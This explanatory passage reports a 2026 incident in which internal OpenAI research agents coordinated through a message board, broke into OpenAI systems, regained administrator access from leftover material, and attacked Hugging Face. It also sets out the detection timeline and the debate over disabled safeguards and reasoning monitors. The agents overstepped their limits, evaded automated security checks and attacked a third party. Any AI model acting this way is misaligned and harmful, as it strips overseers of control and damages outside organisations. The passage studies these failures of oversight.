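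OpenAI set the dates for the investigation and could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the removals mentioned in the report. They also admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their judgements about the text.

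### Detection and shutdown

OpenAI had several chances to notice what was happening before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the first board and finds cases of forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | Staff investigate an alert and trace it to agents using the board, but decide that the test need not stop. |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashes the server. OpenAI discovers a break-in and rebuilds the server. |
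| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarts the tests, and agents create a new board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which locks them out on the 13th. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident. |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests. |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and then informs the public. |
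| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the remaining work that uses the research model and its close relatives. |

The attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked the agents out. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same time, and by early that day the attack's eleven most important coordinators had all stopped. Nobody has publicly explained why. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents probably ended their runs. Losing the coordinators may have weakened the attack, but so many other agents stopped that nobody can separate the two effects. The remaining agents had also found little about the grader. By 13 July, another agent had begun coordinating work.

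Agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. That day, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Two groups can therefore combine their work without running at the same time, as Sahoo and Shenk had suggested with their model of shared records. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, more than ten days after the new board started, and staff began to stop the tests about five and a half hours later.

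### How much control people lost

The incident counts as a loss of control under the European Union's Code of Practice, because for days nobody could reliably direct these agents. It does not meet the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because OpenAI regained control soon after it realised what was happening.

On the published evidence, the incident was a serious deviation, the lowest level on Apollo Research's scale. Neither report estimates the cost, but nothing in them suggests damage near $1.4 billion, where Apollo's next level begins. The harm was also easy to stop once people knew about it, but, as Wiener had warned, they learned too late that they should use the off switch.

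OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" showing that current models make loss-of-control incidents possible. Justin Bullock, quoted in *More on an internal OpenAI model hacking into HuggingFace*, called it one of the first real examples of a loss-of-control scenario. Both descriptions are reasonable if a loss of control can be temporary. But the incident does not support the stronger reading, which Gardels attributes to Russell, that AI has already passed the level beyond which people have no say.

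The agents' goals made them easier to stop. They were trying to pass a test, and some willingly ended their own runs. They often tried to get past automated security checks, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that they tried to hide from humans. A group with the same abilities that was trying to keep running could have used its access to OpenAI's systems to make itself harder to find or shut down. The incident is therefore better evidence of what such a group can do than of what it would do with other goals.

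### The dispute over safeguards

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability, and had not applied others to these tests. It says its usual protections would have made a large difference. In a test it built after the incident, the model's tendency to break into outside systems fell more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

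OpenAI's estimate is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made it afterwards, when it knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if people act on it. Staff had seen the first board in May and again in June, and the second time they let the test continue. The leaders who handled the server crash in July did not know how significant the board was.

*More on an internal OpenAI model hacking into HuggingFace* blames a "colossal failure of supervision and procedure" as well as the models' own misbehaviour. On this view, the missing safeguards are part of the problem rather than an excuse for it. Developers have to test dangerous abilities with some protections off, so their most capable models will regularly run with fewer safeguards than the models customers use. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable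 as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests.

Klonick (2026) argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that the real lesson of the incident was that self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes, not that AI had gone rogue. OpenAI does have an interest in presenting its models as powerful, and ordinary security failures made the attack possible. But Klonick wrote four weeks before the two reports appeared. The evidence that the agents divided up work, recruited volunteers and attacked a company without instructions from any person now comes from their own messages and transcripts, and it does not depend on whether they are called rogue.

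Estimates of how much the outcome would have changed with better safeguards still come mostly from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues thought the filters OpenAI uses to block dangerous hacking requests would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. They did not test this, because they had agreed with OpenAI to leave the effectiveness of safeguards out of the investigation.
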